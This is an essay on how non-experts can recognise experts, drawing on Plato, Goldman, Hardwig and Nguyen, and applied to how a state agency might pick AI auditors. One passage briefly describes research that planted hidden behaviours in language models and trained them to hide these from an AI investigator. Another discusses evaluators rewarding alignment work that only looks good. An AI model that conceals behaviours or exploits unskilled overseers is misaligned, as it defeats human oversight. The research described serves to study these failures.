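# Can non-experts recognise competent experts and AI auditors, and what follows for rule by experts?

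## What it means to recognise an expert

The recognition problem is how to tell who is competent in a field in which one is not competent oneself. Voters face it when they choose a leader without knowing how to run a ministry, and patients face it when they choose a surgeon, often after a short conversation and a look at some certificates. A law that California's governor signed on 9 September 2026 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to work out how it will pick organisations with "demonstrated expertise" in assessing the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), in the words of the statute as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Officials who may never have built an AI model will have to decide which firms know how to look for danger in one.

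Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, traces the problem of recognising experts to Plato's dialogue *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from a man pretending to be one. Much political theory depends on the answer. If ordinary people can tell who is competent, they can elect competent people and rely on specialists for the rest. If they cannot, elections look worse, but so does the obvious alternative of giving power to the knowledgeable, because somebody still has to pick them.

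### Experts and reputed experts

An expert, in Goldman's sense, has far more true beliefs about a field (or far fewer false ones) than the vast majority of people, and can also work out true answers to new questions in it. His definition covers people whose skill lies in judgement, such as scientists, and leaves out violinists and billiards players. It also requires a minimum stock of truths, because if nearly everyone is badly mistaken about a subject, a person who has avoided two or three of the common mistakes is still not an expert. Goldman concedes that this minimum is very vague. A reputed expert is someone widely believed to be an expert, rightly or wrongly, so the term covers charlatans but not unrecognised geniuses.

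Grundmann's *Experts* gives a counterexample to definitions of expertise based on true beliefs. Max knows no advanced mathematics, but his friend Andrew is a world-famous mathematician who promptly answers any question Max passes on. Max can therefore give true answers to new mathematical questions, yet nobody would call him a mathematician. Grundmann instead requires experts to hold more of the evidence than most people do, reason from it better, and reach an adequate standard by doing so. A customer who only wants the right answer can rely on Max as long as Andrew is available. An agency choosing auditors needs a firm with skill of its own, because a firm that merely repeats what a developer's engineers tell it is in Max's position and will not help when the engineers are wrong.

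Whether someone is an expert also depends partly on when they lived. Grundmann counts Ptolemy as an expert astronomer of his day, although Ptolemy did not know that the earth goes round the sun. Franz Gall, who read character from the shape of the skull, was never an expert at this, because nobody can judge character competently that way. To an untrained contemporary, a learned astronomer and a learned phrenologist might have looked much the same. AI auditing is a new field, and it is reasonable to ask which of its methods will prove sound.

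### Services that stay hard to judge

Buyers can judge many purchases after using them, as a diner can judge a meal after eating it. Economists use the term credence good for a product or service whose quality the buyer often cannot verify even after using it. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, give the example of a leaking cooler in a car. If the mechanic replaces only the gasket when the whole cooler needs replacing, the leak returns and the owner learns that the repair was inadequate. But if he replaces the whole cooler when a new gasket would have been enough, or fits a gasket and bills for a cooler, the car runs well and the owner leaves satisfied.

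In one experiment that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer review, a patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 of them recommended some. Many of those 50 may have known the treatment was unnecessary, so the result bears on honesty at least as much as on skill. Still, a patient who had the recommended work done and felt fine afterwards would have considered the visit a success. Having access to expert knowledge seems to help. In a 1993 study, people with a doctor in the family were much less likely to undergo surgery. A few theorists have compared voters to patients, and politicians to experts who know better than the electorate what a public building project or a budget requires.

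Audits are close to a pure case of expert work that outsiders cannot judge, because the people who rely on an audit can see neither how much checking was needed nor how much the auditor did. A clean report followed by a year without problems could come from a good audit, or from a careless audit of a company that had nothing to hide. The market for financial audits has had a long time to solve this problem, with mixed results. *Heterogeneity in Expertise in a Credence Goods Setting*, a study of partners at the Big Four accounting firms in the United States, found that clients paid higher fees for partners who specialised in their industry, even when the audit was simple. But specialisation was associated with fewer later corrections to the accounts only when the audit was difficult, so clients with simple books were apparently paying for expertise that made no difference to that outcome.

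AI makes competence harder to judge. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers keep many of the relevant details confidential, often for good reason, and that interpreting those details takes expert judgement. They add that a sound finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their systems. So even a visible failure does not settle whether the auditor was competent, because the system may have changed since the audit.

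### Judging the answer, the person or the body behind them

Someone in the official's position can try to judge an answer, the person who gives it, or the body that vouches for that person. They may succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another.

Judging the answer means reading the audit report and deciding whether its argument holds. Goldman distinguishes statements that a novice can check from those that only people in the field can check, and he presumes that statements of the second kind make up a large part of any expert's case. The novice is also poorly equipped to judge how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion, even when all of the evidence is true.

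Judging the person takes less knowledge than judging the answer. A juror who did not see the crime can still find out whether a witness was at the scene and has good eyesight. Something similar might work for a scientist or an auditor. Scientists judge a colleague by comparing the colleague's answers with their own, which the philosopher Philip Kitcher calls calibration, but a novice has no answers worth comparing. Grundmann also distinguishes finding out who is a real expert from finding out which of two experts is better. A voter with two candidates mostly has to do the second. The Californian agency has to say yes or no to each applicant, so an ability to rank them is little use, since the better of two applicants may still be incompetent. Even someone correctly identified as an expert can give a wrong answer. Peter Duesberg was already a famous virologist when he began to dispute that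 a virus causes AIDS.

In practice, most people look for a degree or a licence rather than judging the answer or the person. Goldman treats such credentials as a form of agreement among experts, in which established people in the field certify that the newcomer has mastered what they regard as fundamental. The patient must then judge whether the medical board is sound. That is the same kind of question as whether a doctor is competent, though it may well be easier, since there are fewer boards than doctors and a board has a longer public history. For AI, Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme for auditors and, above it, an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation. California's agency will be a vouching body of this sort. It will have to recognise AI safety experts too, because it must include them in the working groups it convenes to write its criteria.

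### What "reliably" would mean

Suppose that 100 firms call themselves auditors of AI systems and that 10 of them are competent. Suppose also that a layperson has some test that passes 80% of the competent firms and 30% of the rest. The test then passes 8 of the 10 competent firms and 27 of the other 90, so 8 of the 35 firms that pass, or about 23%, are competent.

The test has some value. A firm picked at random from the hundred has a one in ten chance of being competent, and a firm that passes has more than double that chance. A fail is even more informative, since only 2 of the 65 firms that fail are competent. But an official who hires a firm because it passed will still get an incompetent one more than three-quarters of the time.

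If half of the firms are competent and the test is unchanged, 40 competent firms and 15 others pass, so 73% of the firms that pass are competent. In general, if a share *p* of the firms is competent, the competent share of those that pass is 0.8*p* / (0.8*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*)).

| Competent firms among 100 | Competent firms that pass | Other firms that pass | Competent share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
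| 10 | 8 | 27 | 23% |
| 50 | 40 | 15 | 73% |
| 90 | 72 | 3 | 96% |

"Reliable" can therefore mean either that the test sorts firms correctly or that a pass can be trusted. The test sorts about equally well in the top two rows, getting 71 firms out of 100 right when 10 are competent and 75 right when 50 are. How far a pass can be trusted differs much more between the rows, and this is what matters to the official. For four out of five passes to be right in the poor pool, the test could let through only 2 of the 90 incompetent firms, instead of the 27 it lets through now. The alternative is to improve the pool before the layperson chooses from it.

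Non-experts also seldom know what share of the pool is competent, and people seem slow to adjust even when experience could teach them. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants decided whether to rely on AI systems of uncertain quality. Their choices moved in the right direction over time, but they still used the systems too little when bad ones were rare and too much when bad ones were common. Giving participants some of the information about the systems helped them avoid the bad ones.

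### Expert advice and expert rule

Epistocracy is a system that gives more political power to people with more political knowledge. Plato's philosopher-kings are the famous example, but present-day proposals are milder. In *Return of the Philosopher King?*, the political philosopher Brennan defends epistocracy and describes five designs. The state could let only citizens who prove their competence vote, or give extra votes to the better educated, as John Stuart Mill wanted. It could draw thousands of citizens by lot and let them earn a vote by taking part in preparatory exercises. It could keep ordinary elections and add an expert body that can veto new laws. Or it could let everyone vote but have them take a quiz on basic political facts at the same time, and weight each vote by the voter's score.

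An elected government that takes expert advice differs from an epistocracy. A health minister may follow the advice of epidemiologists on every point, giving the epidemiologists great influence, but the minister still decides and voters can still remove the government. *What's Wrong with an Epistocratic Council?* (Vandamme 2019) distinguishes the two by whether all citizens have an equal say in choosing their rulers and whether the rulers must afterwards answer to all citizens equally. Knowledgeable people have more influence than others in any democracy, but an epistocracy makes this advantage part of its formal rules.

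The line is less clear for institutions like central banks, which make their own decisions without facing voters but owe their existence to elected bodies. Vandamme allows that one can see them as epistocratic parts of a democratic system. Jeffrey, in *Limited Epistocracy and Political Inclusion*, goes further and defends limited epistocracy, which is rule by institutions with expertise in a non-political field that has become politically important. She thinks governments are already practising it more and more.

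Democracy and epistocracy both face the problem of recognising experts. Voters in a democracy have to choose politicians who can choose advisers, and in an epistocracy somebody has to set the exam. According to Vandamme, Brennan replies that people find it much easier to say what expertise consists of than to identify who has it, so the public could vote on the required competences and a test could identify who has them.

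### Two kinds of AI auditor

The phrase "AI auditor" has two senses. In California's law it means a person or organisation that audits AI on behalf of a third party, checking the internal controls and processes that an AI system needs to comply with state law. If the state agency designates such an auditor as having the right expertise, the auditor becomes an independent verification organisation (IVO). No developer has to hire one, but starting in 2029 a companion law, which CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) summarises, will bar unregistered auditors from selling these audits. Brundage and colleagues have in mind a more searching audit, in which outside specialists with deep access to a leading developer's confidential information verify its claims about safety and security and measure its practices against relevant standards.

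In the other sense, an AI auditor is itself an AI system that examines other AI systems. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, turned to such systems because there were more behaviours to check than its researchers could test by hand. It has since handed the development of one of them, called Petri, to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted hidden behaviours in language models, trained the models not to confess to them, and set an AI investigator to find them. Its success varied widely with its tools and with how the researchers had trained the target. The two kinds of auditor can also be combined, as when a firm lets an AI system do much of its auditing. The official who hires the firm then relies on the firm's ability to judge its own software.

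### The views in dispute

The oldest answer to the recognition problem, that only an expert can recognise an expert, goes back to Plato. Goldman and others disagree, holding that non-experts can use indirect evidence, which they can assess without knowing the field. Goldman lists five kinds. Aristotle, the eighteenth-century mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet and later thinkers in the same tradition argue that many noisy judgements can add up to a good one. Epistocrats conclude that those who know should rule, or at least have a larger share in ruling. Their critics answer that expert rule fails even where the experts are real.

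## The view that only an expert can recognise an expert

In Plato's *Charmides* (1927 translation), Critias proposes to Socrates that temperance, the virtue of good sense and self-control, is a "science of science", a general knowledge of what knowledge and ignorance are. The two men at first expect that rulers with this knowledge would never attempt what they did not understand. They would find the people who did understand it and hand the matter over, and the state would run without mistakes. Socrates then grants for the sake of argument that such knowledge exists, and asks whether it would let anyone pick out a real doctor.

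Medicine differs from other sciences in being about health and disease, as politics is about justice. Someone with only the general science could tell at most that a man knows something or other. To find out whether the man knows medicine, he would have to see whether what the man says about health and disease is true and whether what he does about them is right. But nobody can follow up either point without medical knowledge, so the tester would have to be a doctor too. Anyone else will fail to separate the doctor from a man who pretends to be one, or who sincerely thinks he is. The argument has four premises:

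1. Every art is knowledge of a particular subject.
2. The only way to test whether someone has an art is to examine what they say and do about its subject.
3. Only a person who has the art can judge whether those words are true and those acts right.
4. Knowledge of knowledge in general includes no medicine, building or any other art.

The argument depends mainly on its second premise. The third is easy to grant, since a layman who hears a doctor explain a dose cannot tell whether the dose is right. But he can see that his fever has gone, and he can ask whether the doctor's other patients survived. He needs no medical knowledge to learn these things, and Socrates does not consider them. A defender could answer that they support only a guess, since patients sometimes recover under bad doctors and die under good ones. That is true, but it weakens the conclusion to the claim that laypeople cannot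 *know* who the doctor is, and they might still guess correctly nine times in ten.

The second premise, that only an expert can test an expert, raises a problem for Socrates himself, because in other dialogues he cross-examines people who claim to understand virtue while denying that he understands it. One possible reply is that a person can catch someone in a contradiction without knowing which of the two statements is false. A layperson could then expose some pretenders, but could not confirm in this way that anyone is an expert, because people can be consistently wrong.

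The argument counts against the rulers Critias had in mind as much as against voters, because those rulers would oversee every craft without practising any. Socrates also questions the benefit of such rule, saying that he and Critias agreed too easily that it would be a great good for people to do what they know and leave the rest to others.

### Deferring without being able to check

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, takes an almost equally low view of what laypeople can judge, but concludes that they should defer to experts anyway. He starts from things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He could not collect the evidence for all of them in a lifetime, and he doubts that he could ever follow the mathematics behind relativity. But he has good reason to believe that somebody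 else has good reason to believe them. Hardwig says that a person who cannot follow an expert's reasons also cannot determine whether that person is an expert. Asking the right questions will expose a few quacks, "but only the more obvious ones". A patient with doubts about her cardiologist can ask other physicians, and may even get a ranking from them, but then she depends on those physicians as well.

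Hardwig argues that a patient should defer to an expert rather than diagnose herself, even after reading up a little, because a lesser expert's opinion is still better than her own. He makes an exception for experts who are biased, lying or covering for colleagues. Laypeople have more reason than fellow experts to worry about this, because a fellow expert can test a biased colleague's argument on its merits. When the best experts disagree, the layperson must suspend judgement or choose on a basis that Hardwig admits is not rational.

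The comparison works only if the person she finds knows something. Hardwig defines an expert as someone who has carried out sustained and systematic inquiry, whether or not their views are true, and he thinks outsiders can often find out who has done this. A layperson can certainly learn that someone has studied a subject for twenty years, but phrenologists also studied theirs at length. Hardwig's definition helps where sustained inquiry leads towards the truth, and the layperson would have to know that it does so in a field before relying on anyone in it.

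Hardwig wrote in 1991 that trust must be "at least partially blind", and Goldman notes that he then called it blind without the qualification. Goldman objects that a layperson who lacks the expert's reasons may still have her own reasons to think the expert's are good. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, likewise accepts that people depend on experts but rejects the claim that they have no evidence. Hardwig's 1985 formula already requires a layperson to have good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons, so the dispute is largely about how often laypeople meet that requirement.

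Experts often have to trust one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists collected the data, and five groups in different places analysed it. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper was produced, and none of them, being experimentalists, could have made the changes to theory that the result might require. If, as a strict follower of Socrates would hold, only someone who has mastered the content can recognise competence, then nobody was competent to vouch for the whole paper. Yet physicists rely on such papers all the time and their field still functions, so they must be recognising competence in some other way.

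### Fields with no outside test

Plato's second premise may be true in some fields and not in others. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field obvious if an ordinary adult can recognise success in it. Anyone can tell whether a mechanic got the car to start. Hardly anyone can assess an individual aeronautical engineer, but anyone can notice that planes rarely crash. That is a reason to trust the profession as a whole, and therefore the licences it gives its members. In a subtle field, such as abstract painting, outsiders cannot tell good results from bad. But a subtle field may be linked to an obvious one. For example, nuclear engineers depend on particle physics, and reactors work, so outsiders have some reason to trust particle physicists.

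Nguyen calls a subtle field with no such links a cognitive island. Only people who already have some expertise in it can judge who else does. Morality and aesthetics are the most likely examples, and macroeconomics is a possible one. High finance may have come close to being an island before the mortgage crash, because outsiders found it so hard to check how it worked.

The philosopher Michael Cholbi argued that moral advice is of no use to anyone, because only moral experts can identify moral experts, and they need no advice. Nguyen answers that expertise comes in degrees. Trained musicians, for example, often ask other musicians for advice. Similarly, a person with decent moral judgement can notice that a friend reaches the same conclusions faster, or that an adviser keeps raising objections that turn out, on reflection, to be right.

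This works for people whose judgement is already fairly sound. Suppose a beginner answers yes-or-no questions in some field, is right with probability *q*, and chooses the adviser who agrees with her most often. If an adviser is right with probability *a*, and his mistakes are independent of hers, they are both right or both wrong, and so agree, with probability *qa* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *a*). The table compares an adviser who is right 90% of the time with one who is right 40% of the time.

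| Beginner is right | Agrees with the 90% adviser | Agrees with the 40% adviser | Adviser she picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 48% | The better one |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | Either |
| 40% | 42% | 52% | The worse one |

The better adviser's lead is (2*q* − 1) times the difference between the two advisers' accuracy, so it becomes negative when the beginner is wrong more often than right. She would need mistaken beliefs to do that badly, because pure guessing would not take her accuracy below half.

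These figures also overstate the beginner's ability to pick the better adviser, because they assume that everyone's mistakes are independent. An adviser who learned from the same misleading book and makes all the same mistakes will agree with her every time. Even the beginner who is right 60% of the time would prefer him to the adviser who is right 90% of the time. She would do better to follow Nguyen's examples and ask why she and an adviser agree, for instance whether the adviser has ever changed her mind with an argument that she still thought was good a month later.

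Nguyen calls the bad outcome a runaway echo chamber. It can trap people who are neither lazy nor dishonest, because they check their views with others, as careful people should, and each check makes them surer of the error. In Bert Baumgaertner's computer models, listening to everybody equally solved the problem only when confident people were also more likely to be right. Nguyen's argument is about islands and does not show how common such traps are. The psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested the related claim that people who lack a skill are also bad at judging it.

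Islands create a further problem for institutions. An individual may find a good moral adviser, but people with different moral views will name different advisers, and nobody can settle the disagreement from outside. Nguyen concludes that an island cannot have a "public licence", a way of identifying experts that all sides accept. Similarly, in economics, libertarians and progressives may agree on who is an economist but disagree about which economists to trust. Anyone who wants to give extra power to the wise needs a public licence, and California's agency would need one too if AI auditing turned out to be an island.

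### Hiring and training without understanding

In 2023 John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), applied the sceptical argument to his own field. He compared the many people who hoped AI systems would solve alignment for them to the client in a comedy sketch who asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink. The client does not know enough to see that this is impossible. Wentworth expected such ignorance to be the main obstacle to handing alignment research over to AI, even if the AI was honest.

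He argues that it takes some expertise to tell an expert from a charlatan or a confident fool, so people who do not understand alignment cannot reliably hire for it. He quotes the programmer Paul Graham, who blamed the ugliness of American cars on managers without the taste to recognise a good designer. Training an AI by rating its answers has the same problem, because people who cannot tell good alignment research from bad will reward whatever looks good to them. Trial and error will not solve this, since people correct only the failures they notice.

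One of his examples involves GPT-3, an early language model that continued whatever text it received. Somebody asks it whether people will be happy with the outcome of a plan it has just proposed. A colleague inspects the model's internals, finds no sign of deception, and reports that it is only predicting what text usually follows such a question. The boss is relieved and trusts the answer. But the model was never estimating whether people would be happy, so the absence of deception is no reason to trust the answer. Wentworth thought many people would spot this mistake, but expected the real ones to be subtler.

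Readers objected that people constantly delegate work they could not do themselves, and that it turns out well because checking work is often easier than doing it. Tim Cook could not design an iPhone, and the head of Boeing could not design an airliner. Wentworth replied that he was describing the default, not a rule without exceptions, and that most successful delegation has another explanation. Often the buyer could have done the work himself, wants something standard, such as a simple will, or only needs to keep up appearances. He credited successful delegation in medicine to other doctors, who have some idea when a colleague is going wrong, whereas placebos easily fool patients.

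Wentworth also mentioned his uncle, who runs a septic business and paid for a customer-tracking app that is slow, buggy and unpleasant to use. A reader pointed out that the uncle could see these faults without knowing how to code. Wentworth agreed, but said that his uncle could not tell in advance which developers were competent, could not afford to keep buying apps until he found a good one, and probably did not know how much better the app could have been.

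The readers seem right about the general principle, since the uncle did judge the product. He lacked the money to use that ability to choose people. A large company can try several suppliers and drop the bad ones, if it can see their failures and survive them. Alignment research may meet neither condition.

Another reader listed achievements that anybody could verify. Apollo 11 landed on the moon, and an ordinary clinical trial showed that the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 worked. President Kennedy could have offered a reward for a moon landing without knowing any rocket science. Wentworth mostly accepted this, and the reader accepted that alignment had no comparable test, but they disagreed about how to get one. The reader thought that experts might develop tests simple enough for others to follow, and that AI could already help where people were able to check its proposals. Wentworth thought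 that people would have to learn more alignment themselves, because a client who asks someone else to check the checking still can't judge whether that person has done it well. Researchers have since run experiments on how far AI help of this kind lets non-experts check difficult work.

One reader joked that Wentworth's principle would even prove P = NP, the claim that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most computer scientists believe this claim is false. Wentworth replied that computer scientists begin with an exactly stated problem, whereas clients often misstate what they want. This is probably his best point. If anyone had managed to draw the seven lines, a perfect check against the specification would have approved them, even though the specification was wrong.

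However, if nobody can recognise good alignment research, human researchers have this problem too, with or without AI. Wentworth answered that human expertise grows, and that even partial understanding makes a client a better judge. That is sensible, but his view then differs somewhat from Socrates's and is close to that of Nguyen, who thinks a partial expert can find a better one.

### Where the sceptic is right

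The sceptical argument is weakest where results arrive soon and often and are easy to read. Suppose that one weather forecaster is right on 80% of days and another on 60%. A listener who doesn't know which of them she is hearing can learn this from their record, without knowing any meteorology. Each correct forecast multiplies the odds that she is hearing the better one by 0.8/0.6, and each miss multiplies them by 0.2/0.4. If she is hearing the better one, those odds double about every eight days on average.

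Suppose a dam has a one in a thousand chance of failing each year if a competent engineer inspects it, and a one in a hundred chance if an incompetent one does. Each year without a failure multiplies the odds that the engineer is competent by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, so doubling those odds takes about 77 years, which is longer than an engineer's career. If the engineer inspects 77 dams and none fails, one year provides the same evidence. A failure is far more informative, since it multiplies the odds of incompetence by ten, but that evidence comes too late to prevent the failure.

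Late results cause a similar problem, even when they are clear. A pension adviser's client may learn only after thirty years that the advice was bad, when the adviser has long since retired. Ambiguous results can be worse, because people may see many of them and learn nothing. Physicians in the time of Louis XV saw many patients recover or die, but they had no standard way to evaluate a treatment. The king could have offered a fortune for a smallpox vaccine and still been unable to tell which applicant deserved it. Clinical trials later gave outsiders a much better way to judge medicines without having to become doctors.

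Plato's second premise is close to true of moral advice, much of macroeconomics and the prevention of rare disasters, because outsiders have little to judge the experts by except the content of what they say. It is plainly false of car repair and aviation. Alignment research is a mixed case, since anyone can see a model ignore an instruction, but it takes some understanding to see that a reassuring answer doesn't address the question.

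## The view that non-experts can judge experts by indirect signs

Aristotle rejects Plato's second premise, that only someone with the art can test for it. In the third book of the *Politics* he asks whether ordinary citizens should elect officials and call them to account afterwards, as the lawgiver Solon had allowed in Athens. He begins with the case against: only doctors should judge a doctor, and only people who know geometry can choose a geometer. He replies that in some arts the maker is neither the only judge nor the best one. The person who lives in a house judges it better than its builder, a helmsman judges a rudder better than the carpenter, and the guest judges the feast better than the cook. (His better-known argument, that many people together may judge well, is a separate one.)

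Plato accepted part of this. In the *Republic* he says that the flute player knows which flutes are good and tells the maker what to make. The dispute is over how many arts are like flute-making. Users can judge a piece of work if they know what they want from it and can tell by using it whether they got it. They can therefore judge tailoring, plumbing and most of what they want from a cook. They can judge only part of a builder's work, because a tenant knows that the roof leaks but not whether the beams would survive an earthquake. Similarly, a guest knows whether dinner tasted good but may never learn how it affected his health. In the *Gorgias*, Plato imagines a doctor and a pastry cook competing before a jury of children over which of them understands food, and says that the doctor would starve. Citizens can partly judge government. They notice whether the buses run, but seldom know whether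 a bad budget or a recession abroad cost them their jobs.

Even a good judge of houses has to hire the builder before the house is built. Without knowing how to build, she can look at his earlier houses, ask their owners about the roof, and find out whether the friend who recommended him gets a commission.

### Arguments and debates

Goldman's five kinds of evidence are the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people who assess experts (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. He drew up the list for a novice facing two experts who disagree, and he does not claim that it is complete. American judges already use some of these signs when deciding what scientific testimony a jury may hear. From 1923 the test was whether the method behind the testimony was generally accepted in its field. In 1993 the Supreme Court made general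 acceptance and peer review two of four criteria.

Arguments seem the least promising of the five, because a novice cannot check most of the statements in an expert's case. Goldman calls these statements esoteric, and those she may be able to check exoteric. But she can still watch how two experts argue. If one rebuts all of the other's evidence and the other never rebuts anything, she has some reason to think that the first knows more, even though she cannot tell whether any rebuttal is sound. Goldman puts less weight on quick and smooth answers, since a well-coached witness can give those too.

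Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, proposes the simpler test of whether a speaker responds to objections at all. In her example, a critic of evolution says there are no intermediate fossils between species. A palaeontologist names a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, in which the hind limbs shrink and the nostrils move to the top of the head. The critic repeats that there are no such fossils. A listener who knows nothing about whales can see that the critic has not answered the objection.

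But Anderson acknowledges that the critic would have passed if he had said that two of the animals were reptiles, although that reply is worthless. So the test catches only people who don't bother to invent an answer, and inventing one is easy. An honest expert has to find a true reply, and sometimes has to admit that the matter is unsettled or would take an hour to explain. Her opponent can say whatever sounds best, including claims so new that nobody has prepared for them. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are skilled debaters too. That is probably too strong, because in a written exchange over several weeks the expert has time to check new claims, and readers have time to notice that her opponent has quietly dropped his old ones.

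Displays of open-mindedness have a similar weakness. It is reasonable to expect people who hear out opponents and admit mistakes to be right more often than dogmatists. But promoters of conspiracy theories like to challenge scientists to debates and tell their audiences to think for themselves, while many scientists refuse the debates and tell the public to trust the science. Suppose that 90% of pretenders but only 30% of real experts would accept such a debate. A listener who sees someone accept should then divide the odds that this person is an expert by three. Experts could accept more invitations, but they would spend their time on questions their field settled long ago. And a scientist who stopped relying on colleagues' results to look independent would soon know less than they do.

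### When a second opinion adds something

Counting the experts on each side looks more objective than watching them argue. Goldman uses probability theory to show when it works. Let H be some hypothesis, and suppose a novice learns that expert X believes it. She should multiply her odds on H by

P(X believes H | H is true) / P(X believes H | H is false).

If she then learns that a second expert, Y, believes H too, she needs the probability that both believe it if it is true, divided by the probability that both believe it if it is false. By the rules of probability, this equals the ratio above multiplied by

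P(Y believes H | X believes H, H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, H is false).

Y's belief therefore adds evidence for H only if this second ratio is greater than one, meaning that, given that X believes H, Y is more likely to believe H when H is true than when H is false.

Suppose X has an 80% chance of believing H if H is true and a 20% chance if H is false, and the novice starts out thinking H is 50% likely. Learning that X believes H multiplies her odds by four, which makes H 80% likely. How much Y's agreement adds to this evidence depends on how Y came to agree.

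| Expert Y | Agrees with X if H is true | Agrees with X if H is false | Probability of H after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent and as good as X | 80% | 20% | 94% |
| Influenced by X but checks some of the work | 90% | 60% | 86% |
| Follows X blindly | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Follows X on a whim, less than half the time | 40% | 40% | 80% |

A thousand blind followers would also leave the probability at 80%. If three independent experts, each as good as X, then rejected H, they would divide the odds by 64 and lower the probability to about 6%, despite being outnumbered by more than three hundred to one. This is why Goldman, who assumes that creationists depend more heavily on their leaders' opinions, would not side with them even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists.

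People's opinions can be dependent even when nobody follows anyone else. In an example from Barnett's *Belief Dependence*, Dawn tells the sex of chickens from their head movements, and millions of other people tell it from their strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. Dawn says a certain chicken is female, and the millions say it is male. An onlooker should be undecided, because there are in effect only two opinions, one from each method. John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice could presume experts to be independent until she learns otherwise. Goldman answered that people in the same field very often take their views from the same third person, and that novices may well know this.

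Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, gives a qualified defence of siding with the majority of experts. He agrees that this is often a bad idea, but argues that an opinion which depends on another can still add evidence. In his view, Goldman's proof to the contrary rests on an illegitimate assumption, and Goldman's examples, which include a guru's disciples and the spreading of rumours, are unconvincing.

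Barnett sets out an argument by Jennifer Lackey that shows one way a follower's opinion can count as evidence. Chad copies Beth's answer in a logic exam, but only once he is satisfied that Beth is good at logic. Suppose the question has two possible answers, and an onlooker thinks Beth is equally likely to be a good student, who is right 80% of the time, or a guesser, who is right half the time. For the onlooker, Beth's answer is then 65% likely to be right. If Chad would copy a good student 90% of the time and a guesser 30% of the time, seeing him copy Beth raises that probability to 72.5%. If Chad would copy anyone, it stays at 65%.

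Goldman's inequality gives the same result. Right answers come from good students more often than wrong answers do, so Chad is more likely to copy Beth's answer when it is right. So the inequality still holds, but the rule of thumb that copied opinions are worthless is false. Barnett proposes that a further opinion counts only to the extent that nobody could have predicted it from the opinions already given, so a classmate who always copies whatever Chad copies adds nothing.

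In practice the novice must find out how the experts came to agree, which Levy argues takes expertise. Scientists constantly and rightly rely on one another, but how much they should do so differs between fields and even subfields. So when a dissenter says that most scientists disagree with him because of groupthink, a novice can hardly tell whether he is right. She may be able to learn that several teams in different countries got the same answer using different methods. That is evidence of independence, though it would not reveal a bias that all the teams share.

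### Credentials and interests

Checking credentials is easy and exposes the crudest frauds. *Misplaced trust in expertise* distinguishes three types: fake experts, who lack competence; epistemic trespassers, who are competent in another field; and rogue experts, who are competent in the right field but make claims that the evidence does not support. Del Bigtree, a film producer without medical training, heads an anti-vaccination organisation, and many people came to see him as an authority on vaccines. His background is enough to show that he is no expert. Shiva Ayyadurai, who has a doctorate in biological engineering, said during the pandemic that vitamin C could cure COVID-19. To discount his doctorate, a layperson has to know that biological engineering is not virology. Luc Montagnier, who shared the 2008 Nobel Prize in medicine, later made wild claims about COVID-19 vaccines, and checking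 his credentials would not have helped a layperson to discount them.

Anderson ranks expertise in eight steps, from laypeople up to leaders of the field, and counts a Nobel Prize as a mark of the highest step. Her other criteria might catch a rogue laureate. One is whether he holds crackpot theories on other subjects, and Montagnier also believed the homoeopathic idea that water has a memory. But Anderson tells laypeople to count only theories that the public generally knows to be baseless, and she gives homoeopathy as one that laypeople may not recognise as baseless.

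According to Levy, long-running disputes have people with excellent credentials on both sides. Frederick Seitz, for example, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, supported the campaign against climate science. Such campaigns also set up their own institutes and award their own prizes. A single dissenter with impressive credentials is therefore weak evidence for his view, and the novice must still ask how many people with similar credentials agree with him, and why.

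Non-experts can often discover an expert's interests more easily than the expert's competence. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may choose to fund studies of drugs that look promising, so bias may not explain the whole gap. Readers should still give little weight to a favourable result from a company-sponsored study, but a great deal to an unfavourable one, since these are rare.

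Levy objects that each side in a dispute can accuse the other of bias. Climate scientists point to oil money, and their opponents reply that scientists depend on grants and want prestige. Levy does not think these pressures are equal, but he doubts that a novice who is seriously unsure can tell. The tobacco industry made this harder by paying for sound research into real but rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking. Comparing experts' interests also fails if everyone in a field has the same interest, such as an interest in exaggerating results to attract funding. Goldman thinks novices will find this shared bias much harder to detect than an individual's.

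### Track records

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. They seem to raise Plato's problem again, since a novice who cannot answer a field's questions can hardly mark an expert's past answers. Goldman replies that a statement is esoteric only from a particular position. His example is the statement that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. When he wrote, ordinary people could only guess whether this was true, but on the day anyone in the street there will be able to see whether it is. If many of a person's statements like this keep turning out true, a novice can conclude, without learning any astronomy, that the person knows something. Luck is an unlikely explanation when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks one medicine out of tens of thousands and the patient recovers faster than untreated patients do.

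Track records also help non-experts use the other signs. A few experts whose success anyone can see may have trained others, and may be able to say who else is good. This partly answers the question of who vouches for the medical board, because the chain of vouching can end in results that patients can see for themselves.

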